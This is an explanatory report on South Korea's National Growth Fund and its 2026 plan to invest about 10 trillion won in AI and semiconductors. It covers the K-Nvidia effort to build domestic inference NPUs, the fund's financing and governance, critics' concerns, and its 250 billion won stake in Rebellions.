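# South Korea's 10 trillion won AI investment plan and the National Growth Fund

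## What was announced in March 2026, and what a Korean Nvidia would make

On 17 March 2026 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT and its financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), announced that the National Growth Fund, a state-led investment programme, would invest about 10 trillion won ($6.7 billion) in artificial intelligence (AI) and semiconductors that year. The government had launched the fund three months earlier to finance industries it regards as strategic. According to the FSC's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025), the fund is to supply 150 trillion won over five years, half from government-guaranteed bonds and half from the private sector. One purpose of the 2026 money was to develop a Korean counterpart to Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most of the world's AI. The government calls this effort the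 K-Nvidia project.

### The meeting of 17 March

The two agencies met at the Press Center in central Seoul with the Korea Development Bank (KDB), the state-owned bank that manages the public half of the fund. The chief executives of five Korean chip companies, Rebellions, FuriosaAI, HyperAccel, DeepX and Mobilint, also attended. All five companies design neural processing units (NPUs), chips that only do calculations for neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. Rebellions, FuriosaAI and HyperAccel design mainly for data centres, while DeepX and Mobilint design mainly for cameras, robots and other devices that run AI locally. The executives presented plans for their next generation of products and, as Digital Today reported, stressed that they needed large investment from the fund while they still had a chance to enter world markets.

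Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, contrasted these chips with the graphics processing unit (GPU), the general-purpose parallel chip that made Nvidia's fortune. GPUs lead the market, Bae said in remarks reported in APP's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*, but some people see a limit in their energy use and cost, and the large technology companies are competing to overcome it with NPUs for inference, the running of finished models. In Asia Business Daily's *Two-Track Strategy* (2026), he also called for large purchases of GPUs alongside a growing market for domestic NPUs, and said that Korea had "introduced" 260,000 Nvidia GPUs the year before. That number almost certainly counts chips that Nvidia had agreed to supply. The Financial News editorial *To Nurture a Korean Nvidia, Strengthen Semiconductor Fundamentals First* (2025)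 put the government's own share at 50,000 by 2030, of which it had so far bought 10,000.

FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon said that AI companies need a great deal of capital at the start to build infrastructure, and more at intervals to replace hardware and expand. Lee therefore promised 50 trillion won over five years, about 10 trillion of it in 2026, as "patient" capital, which investors leave in place for years. KDB chairman Park Sang-jin promised to support chip production from design through manufacture to packaging, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Foster 'K-NVIDIA'*.

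The 10 trillion won covers semiconductors as well as AI, although headlines about the meeting often called it an investment in AI. The five-year sum of 50 trillion won also covers both, and the Financial Services Commission's *FSC and MSIT hold joint conference on promoting AI semiconductor industry* (2026) describes it as being for "the AI and semiconductor sector". That sum is a rounded total of two allocations from the fund's launch, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't, private sector launch joint $102 billion fund* (2025) gave as 30 trillion won for AI and 20.9 trillion for semiconductors. If 2026 followed the same proportions, about 6 trillion won would go to AI and 4 trillion to chips. The 10 trillion is a target for what the programme will supply in a year, not a sum of public spending, and Lee described the money as state funds linked with private capital.

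In March, at roughly 1,490 won to the dollar, 10 trillion won came to $6.7 billion. On 1 December, The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026) valued the same sum at $7.55 billion, which implies a rate of about 1,325. The dollar figure rose because the won had strengthened, not because the plan had grown. The December story also covers a different year, reporting what the FSC intends for 2027, and it calls the National Growth Fund the "Public Growth Fund".

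### From a chip strategy to a megaproject

The fund got the idea of a Korean Nvidia from the science ministry. On 18 December 2025, the ministry presented a strategy for the AI chip industry at a ministers' meeting on science and technology. The strategy's goal was five AI chip "unicorns" (unlisted start-ups worth more than 1 trillion won each), according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Distribute 10,000 GPUs Starting February*.

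Financial News' *Government Launches Pan-Ministerial Task Force to Address Coupang Incident* (2025), which mostly covers other business from that meeting, describes the ministry's plans for domestic NPUs. The ministry would help chip designers improve their NPUs, build large test beds for them, and sell the chips abroad in a package with Korean AI models. To create demand, it would have seven public-sector projects use domestic NPUs, including computing for government offices and AI for surveillance cameras, and have makers of cars, home appliances, robots and weapons try them out. The National Growth Fund would finance the development and mass production of new chips, while a smaller policy fund would supply over 300 billion won to young companies by 2030.

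Public customers matter because buyers have little reason to trust a chip that nobody has used at scale. The ministry had begun to address that problem the same month with K-Perf, a common measure of chip performance. Fifteen organisations backed it, including chip designers and the cloud companies that might buy from them, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Public Release of Domestic NPU Performance Indicator*.

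The ministry proposed the K-Nvidia project to the FSC, and on 19 December Lee presented it to President Lee Jae Myung as one of the fund's first seven megaprojects, the large projects that the government has named as priorities. Asia Business Daily's *First Investment of 150 Trillion Won National Growth Fund Targets Seven Projects* lists the other six:

- a national AI computing centre
- a foundry for advanced AI chips in Pyeongtaek
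- a plant for power semiconductors in North Chungcheong province
- energy infrastructure for the chip cluster in Yongin
- an offshore wind farm in South Jeolla province
- a factory for solid-state battery materials in Ulsan

At least four of these six also concern AI or semiconductors, so the chip designers share the year's 10 trillion won with much larger building projects.

### Training, inference and the parts of an AI chip

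A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the text so far. Training sets the weights. Thousands of chips run huge quantities of text through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next word, and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks. Inference comes after training, when the weights no longer change and chips only apply them to what a user has typed.

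Engineers developed GPUs to draw images for video games, which requires doing the same simple calculation for millions of points at once. Neural networks need the same sort of bulk arithmetic, and because programmers can adapt a GPU to almost any parallel task, researchers could use GPUs for each new kind of model. An NPU is less flexible because its circuits are designed for the few operations that neural networks repeat, but this allows it to be smaller, cheaper to run, or both.

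Nvidia is a fabless firm, meaning that it designs chips but owns no factories to make them. It pays foundries, or contract manufacturers, to produce its chips, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. The five Korean designers work the same way. A data-centre chip also needs memory, and the fastest kind in common use is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which manufacturers stack thin memory chips and mount the stack right beside the processor. A stack of HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026, can deliver about 2,000 gigabytes a second, according to two Google engineers, Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. The leading HBM makers, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, are both Korean.

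### What happens when a model adds one word

The argument for a separate inference chip starts from the work that hardware does for each word of an answer. For example, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from the American company Meta, has 8 billion weights. Patel and Singh (2026) calculate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that these take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the model runs on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, the weights sit in the HBM because the processor itself can hold only a small fraction of them.

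The chip processes all the words of a question together. It uses each weight it reads from memory on every word, so the arithmetic circuits stay busy. Training works in a similar way. But the model has to write its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, because each token depends on the one before.

To generate one token, the chip fetches the first layer's weights from the HBM and multiplies them with the numbers that represent the latest token. It also reads the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier text so the chip doesn't have to compute them again. The result passes to the next layer, and the chip fetches that layer's weights, repeating the process through the whole model. After the last layer, it has a score for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and starts again from the first layer, where it must begin fetching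 all 16 gigabytes again.

The H100's memory can deliver at most 3,350 gigabytes a second, so fetching the weights takes nearly 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion operations in total. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) gives the H100's peak rate as about 990 trillion operations a second, and at that rate the arithmetic takes 16 millionths of a second. Fetching the weights therefore takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic.

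Energy follows the same pattern. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses measured values for the H100 of 11.68 picojoules to move one bit from HBM and 0.52 picojoules for one arithmetic operation. At those values, a 16-bit weight takes about 187 picojoules to fetch and 1 to use. For the whole token, fetching takes about 1.5 joules and arithmetic less than a hundredth of a joule, not counting the power the chip draws simply by being on.

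Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once. If a hundred people are waiting for their next token, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it a hundred times. Measurements on two generations of Nvidia GPUs in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) fit this account: larger batches spread the work of reading the weights across more users, while longer conversations add work for each user, because users can't share a key-value cache. For Llama 3 8B, that cache takes about half a gigabyte after 4,000 tokens. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 120 such conversations after the weights are loaded, well short of the 300 needed to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. At 128,000 tokens, the cache for one conversation is larger than the model.

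The simple calculation assumes that a chip reaches its peak memory speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of models of about this size with a single user, in which the H100 reached only 27% of its peak memory speed, while the L4, a much slower Nvidia chip, reached 81% of its own. At 27%, a token on the H100 would take closer to 18 milliseconds than 5. Faster memory therefore adds less speed than the specifications suggest, and a designer who hopes to beat Nvidia on this task has to get more than the memory right.

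### Why Nvidia is hard to displace

Patel and Singh cite estimates that GPUs earn about 80% of all revenue from AI processors and that Nvidia alone will hold 70–75% of the market through the decade. Nvidia owes much of that position to software. Since 2007 it has offered CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made routines that work only on its own chips. Most researchers use frameworks such as PyTorch, which call Nvidia's routines, rather than writing CUDA code themselves. Nvidia's engineers have spent nearly two decades tuning those routines for each new chip. A rival has to write software that translates the same models into instructions for its own hardware, and do so again whenever a new type of model appears. Its customers must then test the result and retrain their staff. Because of this extra work, a rival's chip can lose to Nvidia's even if its specifications are better.

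Model size adds a second difficulty. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 fills 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than one H100 can hold, and the largest models need many chips that exchange partial results for every token. Ma and Patterson point out that these messages are small and frequent, so delay matters more than capacity. Nvidia sells its own links between GPUs, called NVLink, and has owned Mellanox, a leading maker of data-centre networks, since 2020. It offers large customers a working system of many GPUs, while a start-up that has only a chip must find the links and networking elsewhere.

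Supply is another obstacle. Yuan and Long describe HBM and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor as sold out into 2026–27. A company that orders in Nvidia's volumes can reserve production years ahead, but a newcomer with a good design may not find a manufacturer with spare capacity.

The ministry plans to start with inference. Park Tae-wan, the official in charge of the policy, told the March meeting that the market was shifting from general-purpose chips to efficient ones that use little power and cost little. This approach has good technical support. Ma and Patterson, whose employer designs its own AI chips, wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU solely for language-model inference, and that existing GPUs were inefficient at producing tokens. The software problem is also smaller, because a chip that runs a limited number of finished models doesn't have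 to support every experiment a researcher might try.

But the energy argument is weaker than the minister suggested. An NPU that fetches the same weights from the same kind of memory uses about as much energy to do it. It has to save energy in other ways, such as storing weights in fewer bits or keeping more data on the chip, and GPU designers use some of these methods too. The American start-ups Groq and Cerebras relied entirely on memory inside the processor, but Ma and Patterson recount that language models soon outgrew it and both companies had to add external memory.

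GPUs also become far cheaper to run when there are enough users. Yuan and Long estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, costs about $21 per million tokens on a single server of eight H100s and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 GPUs with thousands of users. They are arguing for a particular commercial inference chip, so their comparisons deserve some caution, but this one weakens their own case. If it is right, a new chip has its best chance with companies and public bodies that want their own systems and have few users at any one time. Other firms have seen the same opportunity. Google and Amazon make their own AI chips, and several American start-ups design chips specifically for language models.

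The ministry once asked for 940.5 billion won to build data centres around domestic AI chips, aiming to use a tenth of the energy of GPU-based ones. The state institute that evaluates research spending was sceptical, and its feasibility study cut the sum to 403.1 billion. Asia Business Daily's *Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy* reported in March 2025 that the reviewers objected that the ministry had no plan for obtaining chips that could do training, and found little evidence that Rebellions' or FuriosaAI's products could do it. The December 2025 strategy did not really refute these objections, since it started with inference and left training to Nvidia's GPUs for the time being.

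In August 2026 the ministry partnered with AMD, Nvidia's American rival, to add another supplier of GPUs. The partners plan to explore systems that combine AMD's processors with Korean NPUs, and AMD presents this as a way for Korea to move beyond a single vendor. With this approach, a Korean Nvidia would make NPUs that work alongside another company's GPUs, and the software to run them. That business would be narrower than Nvidia's, but perhaps more realistic.

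### Where Korea starts from

Korea is the world's strongest producer of memory chips but urgently needs to catch up in other kinds of chip and in packaging, according to a trade ministry statement of 10 December 2025 summarised in MLex's *South Korea unveils strategies to strengthen AI chip sectors* (2025). Nvidia's success has been very good for Korean industry, since every data-centre GPU needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

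South Korea is weak in processor design. *K-팹리스일병구하기* (2025), a study by the research institute of the accounting firm Samil PwC, puts the country's share of the world's fabless business at about 1%. A Financial News editorial quotes a committee of the National Academy of Engineering as saying that Korean AI semiconductors have "no presence except for High Bandwidth Memory" (HBM). The editorial also cites forecasts by the research firm Gartner that, between 2025 and 2030, sales of HBM will grow from $20 billion to $60 billion, sales of GPUs from $70 billion to $180 billion, and sales of custom chips, which include NPUs, from $21 billion to $70 billion.

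The government had tried to help chip designers before the fund existed, but on a much smaller scale. The broad semiconductor plan it announced on 10 December set aside only 1.27 trillion won for AI chips by 2030, according to Financial News' *Leap to Become World's No. 2 in Semiconductors* (2025). Private investors had not filled the gap. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry calculated that South Korea drew about 1% of the world's venture investment in AI in the first three quarters of 2025, one seventy-third of the US total.

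## How the National Growth Fund raises, divides and approves its money

The National Growth Fund grew out of a 2024 programme in which the government had KDB offer chip companies 17 trillion won in low-interest loans over three years. Kim Ki-tae, an FSC official, designed the programme and later the fund's structure. Kim recalled in The Asia Business Daily's *From Low-Interest Semiconductor Loans to a 150 Trillion Won Fund* that some people had wanted direct subsidies, but the state could not afford large ones, and the loans cut companies' financing costs for relatively little public money. Loans suit companies with factories and steady sales but are much less useful to a chip designer that won't have the revenue to repay them for years, so the government wanted a fund that could also buy shares.

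### The law and the guarantee

In March 2025, three months before Lee Jae Myung became president, the government proposed a fund at KDB that would invest and lend up to 50 trillion won over five years. BKL's *SOUTH KOREAN GOVERNMENT ANNOUNCES 「PLAN TO ESTABLISH HIGH-TECH STRATEGIC INDUSTRY FUND」* (2025), a law firm's summary of the proposal, gives the fund an operating life of 20 years. The fund would therefore have about 15 years after its last new investment to collect loans and sell shares.

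On 27 August 2025, the National Assembly passed an amendment to the Korea Development Bank Act sponsored by both ruling and opposition parties. According to The Asia Business Daily's *50 Trillion Won Advanced Industry Fund to Be Established*, the amendment created the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund within the bank, funded mainly by state-guaranteed bonds. It also raised the limit on the capital the government may put into the bank from 30 trillion to 45 trillion won. The Assembly separately passed a motion for the guarantee, which commits the state to repay the bonds if the fund can't.

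The Assembly had already revised the same law in April 2020 to create a bailout fund for key industries struggling in the pandemic, backed by 40 trillion won of state-guaranteed bonds (Financial Services Commission, *Revised Law Paves Way To Create Bailout Fund for Key Industries*, 2020). That fund was for established businesses in an emergency, while the new one can also buy shares in companies that have never made a profit.

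In August the government was planning a total of about 100 trillion won, including 50 trillion of public money. President Lee raised the total to 150 trillion on 10 September, the day after the government promulgated the law, according to Financial News' *National Growth Fund 150 Trillion+α... Foundation for Korea's Future* (2025). The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund's half grew to 75 trillion, and banks, companies and the public are to provide the other half.

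### Borrowed money, private money and a little from the budget

The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund raises its half by selling state-guaranteed bonds, so investors accept an interest rate close to the government's own. The Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025) says KDB will contribute enough of its own money to cover the interest. The fund needs this because bondholders expect interest every year, while shares in a young company usually pay nothing until someone sells them. If all 75 trillion won were outstanding at 3%, interest would be 2.25 trillion won a year, and payments from the fund's borrowers would cover only part of it. The state owns KDB, so its contribution is also public money, though it doesn't appear in the budget as spending on the fund.

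Guaranteed bonds also do not count toward the official national debt. Koreans call such obligations "shadow debt", and the government reports them to the Assembly in a separate plan. 안 (2026), in *국가보증·공공기관 부채 눈덩이…'그림자 부채' 4년뒤 1천155조*, reported that under the latest plan the fund's guaranteed bonds would rise from 6.4 trillion won in 2026 to 78.5 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure exceeds 75 trillion because the government decided in July 2026 to enlarge the whole programme.

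The private half is not firmly committed, although officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that 75 trillion won was a minimum. The FSC expects banks and pension funds to join voluntarily. A senior official at a securities firm, speaking anonymously in The Asia Business Daily's *Expert Opinions from the Financial Investment Sector* (2025), expected the government to press them harder. The official said that the four largest banks had each discussed putting in at least 10 trillion won, which together would make up over half of the private money, and that this would leave them with that much less to lend to other borrowers.

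The 2026 budget provides only 1 trillion won for the fund, about 0.14% of the 727.9 trillion won in total spending that The Korea Times' *Assembly clears 2026 budget before deadline* (2025) reported. The government puts this money into KDB as first-loss, or subordinated, capital, which absorbs losses before other investors do.

Suppose an investment fund holds 100 billion won, of which 10 billion is first-loss capital from the state and 90 billion comes from banks. If its investments lose 8 billion won, the state bears the whole loss. If they lose 30 billion, the state loses its 10 billion and the banks lose the other 20 billion, or 22% of what they put in. Without the state's protection, the banks would have lost 30%. A small amount of public money can make a risky fund acceptable to cautious investors, but it protects them much better against small losses than against large ones.

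One trillion won is a small amount for a programme of this size. Even if all of it went to cover losses on the 10 trillion won that the fund planned to put into shares in 2026, losses of more than a tenth would use it up. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission's New Projects Budget for Next Year* (2025) cites a review of the budget proposal by Jung Myung-ho, a senior expert on the staff of the Assembly committee that oversees the FSC. Jung objected that the FSC had asked for the money without a concrete business plan. He also pointed out that the programme had grown by half since officials drafted the request, so the amount of first-loss capital needed to change too.

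In April 2026 the FSC announced another way to protect private investors. In high-risk or very long-term projects, the public share of an investment would be subordinated, meaning it would take the first losses (Financial Services Commission, *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years*, 2026). Where that share comes from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, the state would be covering those losses with borrowed money.

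### Four ways to supply the money

Over five years, the FSC plans to supply 15 trillion won as direct investment, 35 trillion as indirect investment, 50 trillion as infrastructure finance and 50 trillion as low-interest loans. It plans to supply a fifth of each amount in 2026, or 30 trillion won in total.

In a direct investment, the fund itself buys shares in an existing company or in a new one that partners create for a single project, such as a factory. The company does not have to pay this money back. If it fails, its creditors have first claim on what is left, and the fund may lose its whole investment. If the company does well, the fund recovers its money by selling the shares, most easily once the company is listed on a stock exchange. Under the March 2025 proposal, the fund's shares in jointly owned factory companies would have carried no votes, so the state would have risked its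 money without a shareholder's say in how those companies were run.

For indirect investment, the state and private investors pool money in funds whose private managers choose the companies. The committee that approves the programme's other investments doesn't vote on these deals, according to 이데일리's *국민성장펀드 정책성펀드, 7.2조 규모로 조기 결성* (2026). Investors get their money back when the manager sells the holdings, and they share the losses once any first-loss capital has run out. The public share varies. The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund is to supply 75% of the money for one type of fund, because that type will hold its investments for over ten years, longer than most private investors will wait.

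Infrastructure finance pays for things that many companies use, such as power plants, data centres and water systems. Requests for 2026 included a project to reuse wastewater from the chip plants at Pyeongtaek and a floating solar farm to supply the national AI computing centre. Usually, a separate company builds the facility and repays lenders and investors from customer payments, often over decades. Lenders and investors can lose money if construction costs too much or the facility attracts too few customers. Under the original proposal, as summarised by BKL, the fund would take a subordinated position in very long-term projects, including electricity and water, so that KDB and private banks could lend more safely alongside it.

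Low-interest loans pay for factories, equipment and research at 2–3% a year, close to the government's own borrowing cost. The borrower owes the money even if the project fails, so the state loses only if the whole company can't pay. But the fund earns very little on these loans, so it has little profit to cover defaults. Private banks may lend alongside the fund when a borrower needs a particularly large sum.

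The FSC promised in September 2025 that the fund would supply more money as investment than as credit. Direct and indirect investment total 50 trillion won, the same as the low-interest loans, so the promise depends on the infrastructure money, which can take either form. To keep the promise, the fund would have to put at least 25 trillion won of that money into shares rather than loans. Direct investment, which suits a young chip designer best, is the smallest of the fund's four instruments.

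### The plan for 2026

The FSC and other ministries published the 2026 plan on 16 December 2025. The Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that it set aside 6 trillion won for AI, 4.2 trillion for semiconductors and 3.1 trillion for future vehicles and mobility. The AI and semiconductor allocations total 10.2 trillion won, which is evidently the "about 10 trillion" of the March announcement. The meeting with the chip designers thus publicised a three-month-old allocation and added no new money.

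The FSC said it would approve more than the 30 trillion won total if there was enough demand, to give the programme a strong start.

The plan also reserved over 12 trillion won, 40% of the total, for places outside the capital region around Seoul. Over five years, the same share would come to 60 trillion won. Kim called this target very challenging because most of the country's advanced industry is in the capital region. The FSC plans to reach it mainly by financing power plants, data centres and other infrastructure, and through funds dedicated to particular regions. One of these funds is to receive at least 200 billion won a year and put 60% or more of its investments into regional businesses. That is small compared with 12 trillion, so most of the regional money will have to go into large construction projects. One of the largest projects is in Pyeongtaek, which doesn't count towards the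 target because it is inside the capital region.

### From application to payment

Imagine that a company designing AI chips wants the fund to buy 100 billion won of its shares. It has a better chance if its work belongs to a megaproject such as K-Nvidia. On 14 April 2026 the FSC added a second batch to the first seven:

- sovereign AI, meaning AI models, chips and computing that a country can supply without depending on foreign firms
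- biotechnology and vaccines
- a plant for OLED displays
- future mobility and defence
- energy infrastructure
- robotics, hydrogen, AI and energy projects at Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on the west coast

Every investment needs its own approval, even within a megaproject. The Financial Services Commission (FSC) presented the second batch to the fund's strategy committee, whose three chairs are FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon, Seo Jung-jin of the drug company Celltrion and Park Hyeon-joo of the financial group Mirae Asset. The committee advises on the fund's direction but has no vote on individual investments, according to the FSC.

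Applications go to the fund's secretariat at KDB. By the end of November 2025 the government had received more than 100 requests totalling 153 trillion won, which was more than the whole five-year programme and about five times the plan for 2026. Officials said they would favour projects that could benefit other companies in the same industry, make the industry more competitive, and create growth and jobs in the regions.

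Young companies may have trouble even being considered. The FSC acknowledged in April that KDB and the large financial groups found most of the candidates and paid more attention to a company's finances than to its technology. It therefore planned another body, with venture capital and private equity firms as members, to look for promising companies the banks had missed.

If KDB supports the application, it goes to an investment deliberation committee and then to the fund management deliberation committee, which makes the decision. The March 2025 proposal gave the second committee seven members. A committee of the National Assembly would recommend two, the finance minister, the trade minister, the FSC chairman and the head of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry would each recommend one, and KDB would nominate one of its own employees. The two ministers, the FSC chairman and state-owned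 KDB would therefore have chosen four of the seven members, a majority.

Approval is the fund's decision to finance a project, and the money may follow months later. The two sides still have to sign contracts, other investors may have to commit their shares, and a company building a factory draws on its loan as the bills arrive. In early December 2026, *국민성장펀드에 7.2조원 뭉칫돈···첨단산업 모험자본 공급 본격화* (박, 2026) put the year's approvals at over 32 trillion won, more than planned. Yet the government expected the fund to have only 6.4 trillion won of guaranteed bonds outstanding in 2026. Private money explains part of the difference, but the fund had probably not yet paid out much of what it had approved.

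### Why the earlier policy funds made small investments

South Korean governments have set up investment funds for favoured industries before, including the Innovation Growth Fund and the New Deal Fund. The state and KDB put in the first money, and private managers raised the rest and chose the companies. Kim said the government had little influence over where the money went once it had picked the managers. The managers cared most about returns and getting their money out, so they made smaller investments for shorter periods. The average stake was 5 to 6 billion won, so an AI chip company raising 300 billion won would have needed 50 to 60 of them.

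The focus on returns did not produce especially good ones either. A version of the New Deal Fund for the general public launched in 2021, and Jung's review found that seven of the ten funds that had matured returned less than 5%. Managers of policy funds earn a performance bonus only when returns exceed 7 or 8%, so these returns were poor by the industry's own standard. The government had also faced complaints that it was unfair to use public money to protect the savers' principal, an issue that came up again with the savers' fund of 2026.

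Direct investment is the main solution to the problem of size, because the fund can put several hundred billion won into a single company without asking a private manager. Kim gave the chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI as examples, along with an offshore wind farm that needs trillions of won. The government has also kept the older method, indirect investment, which accounts for 35 trillion of the 150 trillion won, more than twice as much as direct investment. The 2026 plan merges several older policy funds into the new programme. The FSC says it will now choose managers for their ability to build up companies rather than for quick returns. That may help, but managers whose bonuses depend on returns will still have reason to sell early.

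### What a lower risk weight does for a bank

The private half of the programme depends heavily on banks, and until recently capital rules made it expensive for them to take part. A bank has to finance part of its assets with its own capital, mostly money from shareholders and retained profits, so that it can absorb losses without failing its depositors. Regulators multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight and require capital equal to a percentage of the result. The international minimum is 8%, although banks normally hold more.

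The FSC cut the weight on investments in policy funds that meet certain conditions from 400% to 100%. For a bank that puts 100 billion won into such a fund, the sum changes as follows:

| | Risk weight of 400% | Risk weight of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 100 billion won | 100 billion won |
| Risk-weighted amount | 400 billion won | 100 billion won |
| Capital required at 8% | 32 billion won | 8 billion won |

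The change frees 24 billion won of capital for other uses, or lets the bank invest 400 billion won with the 32 billion it previously needed to invest 100 billion. It costs the government nothing up front, and it probably attracts banks more than the 1 trillion won in the budget does.

The companies in the fund are no safer under the new weight, which is the standard one for a loan to a company without a credit rating. A lender also has a legal claim to repayment that an investor in a fund lacks. The state's first-loss capital partly justifies the lower weight. If the state adds 25 billion won of first-loss capital to the bank's 100 billion, and the fund then loses 40% of its value, or 50 billion won, the state and the bank each lose 25 billion. The bank's loss is three times the capital that the new rule requires it to hold against the investment, so its other capital would have to cover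 the rest. A large bank could easily absorb one such loss, but several funds that invest in the same few industries might fail together.

The FSC also wrote rules that limit financial institutions' liability for losses on the fund's projects. Korean banks have long preferred mortgages because they can sell the house if the borrower stops paying, and a loan officer who expects punishment for a failed investment has a strong reason to keep favoring them. The protection makes sense for honest mistakes, but it also weakens one incentive to examine deals carefully.

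### Who chooses, and who pays for mistakes

The most common objection to the programme is that officials will choose badly. Seo Joon-sik, an economist at Soongsil University, supported the fund but compared it to irrigation channels dug in a hurry that end up supplying a swimming pool instead of a farm. Choi Tae-won, chairman of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, welcomed the money but said that success would depend on who had the foresight to choose well. Cheon Jun-beom, a lawyer and vice president of the Korea Corporate Governance Forum, was more worried about supervision. Cheon argued that with government, banks and industry all taking part, nobody might be watching, and each might take risks at the others' expense.

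Kim's reply to the companies and regions that felt left out was that Korea is competing with other countries, so its firms should stop fighting each other. That doesn't explain why a committee would recognise the right firms. Lee Eog-weon offered a better defence at a seminar in May 2026. He said the fund lowers the cost of capital for risky and innovative businesses and draws money away from real estate and lending against collateral (The Asia Business Daily, *Distinction Between Large and Small Companies Is Meaningless*, 2026). On this view, officials only have to improve on banks that hardly finance such companies, not on a well-functioning market.

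Ha Keon-hyeong, a researcher at Shinhan Securities, supported that argument with figures at the same seminar. Less than 10% of bank lending went to high-risk technology industries, where borrowers have little collateral, and only 33.8% of Korean start-ups survived for five years. Ha concluded that private investors would not commit money unless the state shared the early risk. With a survival rate that low, sharing the risk will also expose the state to losses from failed companies.

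When the FSC enlarged the programme in July 2026, it made a concession on procedure, promising to add a risk management committee and another to manage investments after the fund had made them. 박 and 김 (2026), in *국민성장펀드 50조 늘려 200조… 우주항공 등 미래전략산업도 지원*, reported that the FSC wanted decisions to be as objective and transparent as those of the National Pension Service, the country's largest investor. The FSC planned to set up both committees in September, more than half a year after the fund began approving investments.

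Economists also disagree about how the programme affects companies outside it. Ahn Dong-hyun of Seoul National University warned that a large supply of new KDB bonds would push up interest rates and make it harder for firms in other industries to sell their own bonds. Lee Byung-yoon of the Korea Institute of Finance, a research institute, expected the fund to attract more private investment than it displaced. Lee argued that when the state takes the first losses, other investors face less risk and can see that the project has government support. Both could be right, because Lee was describing investors in the projects the fund chooses, while Ahn was describing the firms it leaves out. But government support may also attract money to a poor project, so the amount of private capital in a deal may be weak evidence that the committee chose well.

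The guaranteed debt is the other main concern. Park Hyung-soo, an opposition lawmaker, named the fund as one of the most worrying items in the 2026 budget in The Asia Business Daily's *National Debt Expected to Surpass 2,000 Trillion Won*. Kim Woo-cheol, an economist at the University of Seoul, said in September 2026 that guaranteed debt doesn't automatically become national debt, but that the government has to take it on if a recession leaves the borrowing institution unable to pay. He singled out advanced industries as a field where profits and repayment are uncertain.

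By 2030 the fund's bonds should make up half of all state-guaranteed debt and equal about 2% of GDP, which is manageable for a country whose direct debt is under half of GDP. If the fund lost a tenth of the 78.5 trillion won, the cost would be roughly 1% of a year's government spending, partly offset by interest from borrowers and profits on successful shares. The timing of the losses could matter more than their size. The government expects its debt to fall below 50% of GDP largely because a semiconductor boom is raising national income, and the fund is investing much of its money in the same industry. If chip sales slump, the state may have to pay the fund's bondholders just as tax revenue falls.

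## Rebellions, the fund's first direct shareholding

On 26 March 2026, the committee that decides on the National Growth Fund's investments approved its first direct purchase of shares. The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund would put 250 billion won into Rebellions, which designs NPUs for data centres. The committee had already approved funding for an offshore wind farm, a battery-materials plant and Samsung's chip plant in Pyeongtaek. Rebellions was a riskier choice because it was a young company whose newest chip had yet to reach the market. An FSC official quoted in Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Makes Direct Investment of 250 Billion Won* expected the investment to help share the technical uncertainty such companies face.

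### A start-up with powerful shareholders

Park Sung-hyun, the chief executive, started Rebellions in 2020 with several co-founders, including Oh Jin-wook, who had designed AI chips at IBM. According to Gordon's (2026) Fortune profile, *Rebellions CEO Sunghyun Park bets Korea’s sovereign AI push will pay off*, Park has a doctorate from MIT and had worked as a chip engineer at Intel, SpaceX and the bank Morgan Stanley. In 2024 the company merged with Sapeon, a chip designer backed by SK Group, the conglomerate that owns SK hynix and the mobile operator SK Telecom. Samsung invested a year later. The telecoms company KT, the British chip designer Arm and the American chip company Marvell are also shareholders.

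Samsung and SK hynix are rivals in memory chips, but both can gain from Rebellions' success. Samsung's foundry makes Rebellions' chips, both companies can sell it memory, and SK Telecom and KT use its products. Park told Gordon that the government had said "We need one champion" and asked these companies to help. The fund has nevertheless backed more than one company, approving an investment in FuriosaAI two months after it backed Rebellions.

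Rebellions had raised 92 billion, 185 billion and 350 billion won in its three earlier main rounds, or 627 billion in total. Its March 2026 round was slightly larger than all three combined.

### From 600 billion to 640 billion won

The FSC announced a round of 600 billion won. Digital Today listed 250 billion from the fund, 50 billion from KDB and 300 billion from private investors, including the financial group Mirae Asset. Five days later Rebellions announced a total of 640 billion. *리벨리온, 6400억 투자 유치...기업가치 3.4조* (전, 2026) reported that the extra money came from existing shareholders who used their pre-emptive rights. A pre-emptive right lets a shareholder buy part of a new share issue so that its stake shrinks less. The state's contribution stayed at 300 billion won, a little under half of the final round, while the private part rose to 340 billion.

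The two published valuations are also consistent. Investors agreed on a pre-money valuation (before the new investment) of about 2.7 trillion won. Adding the 640 billion won investment gives a post-money valuation of about 3.34 trillion won, close to the 3.4 trillion won the company announced. Rounding of the 2.7 trillion figure probably explains the difference.

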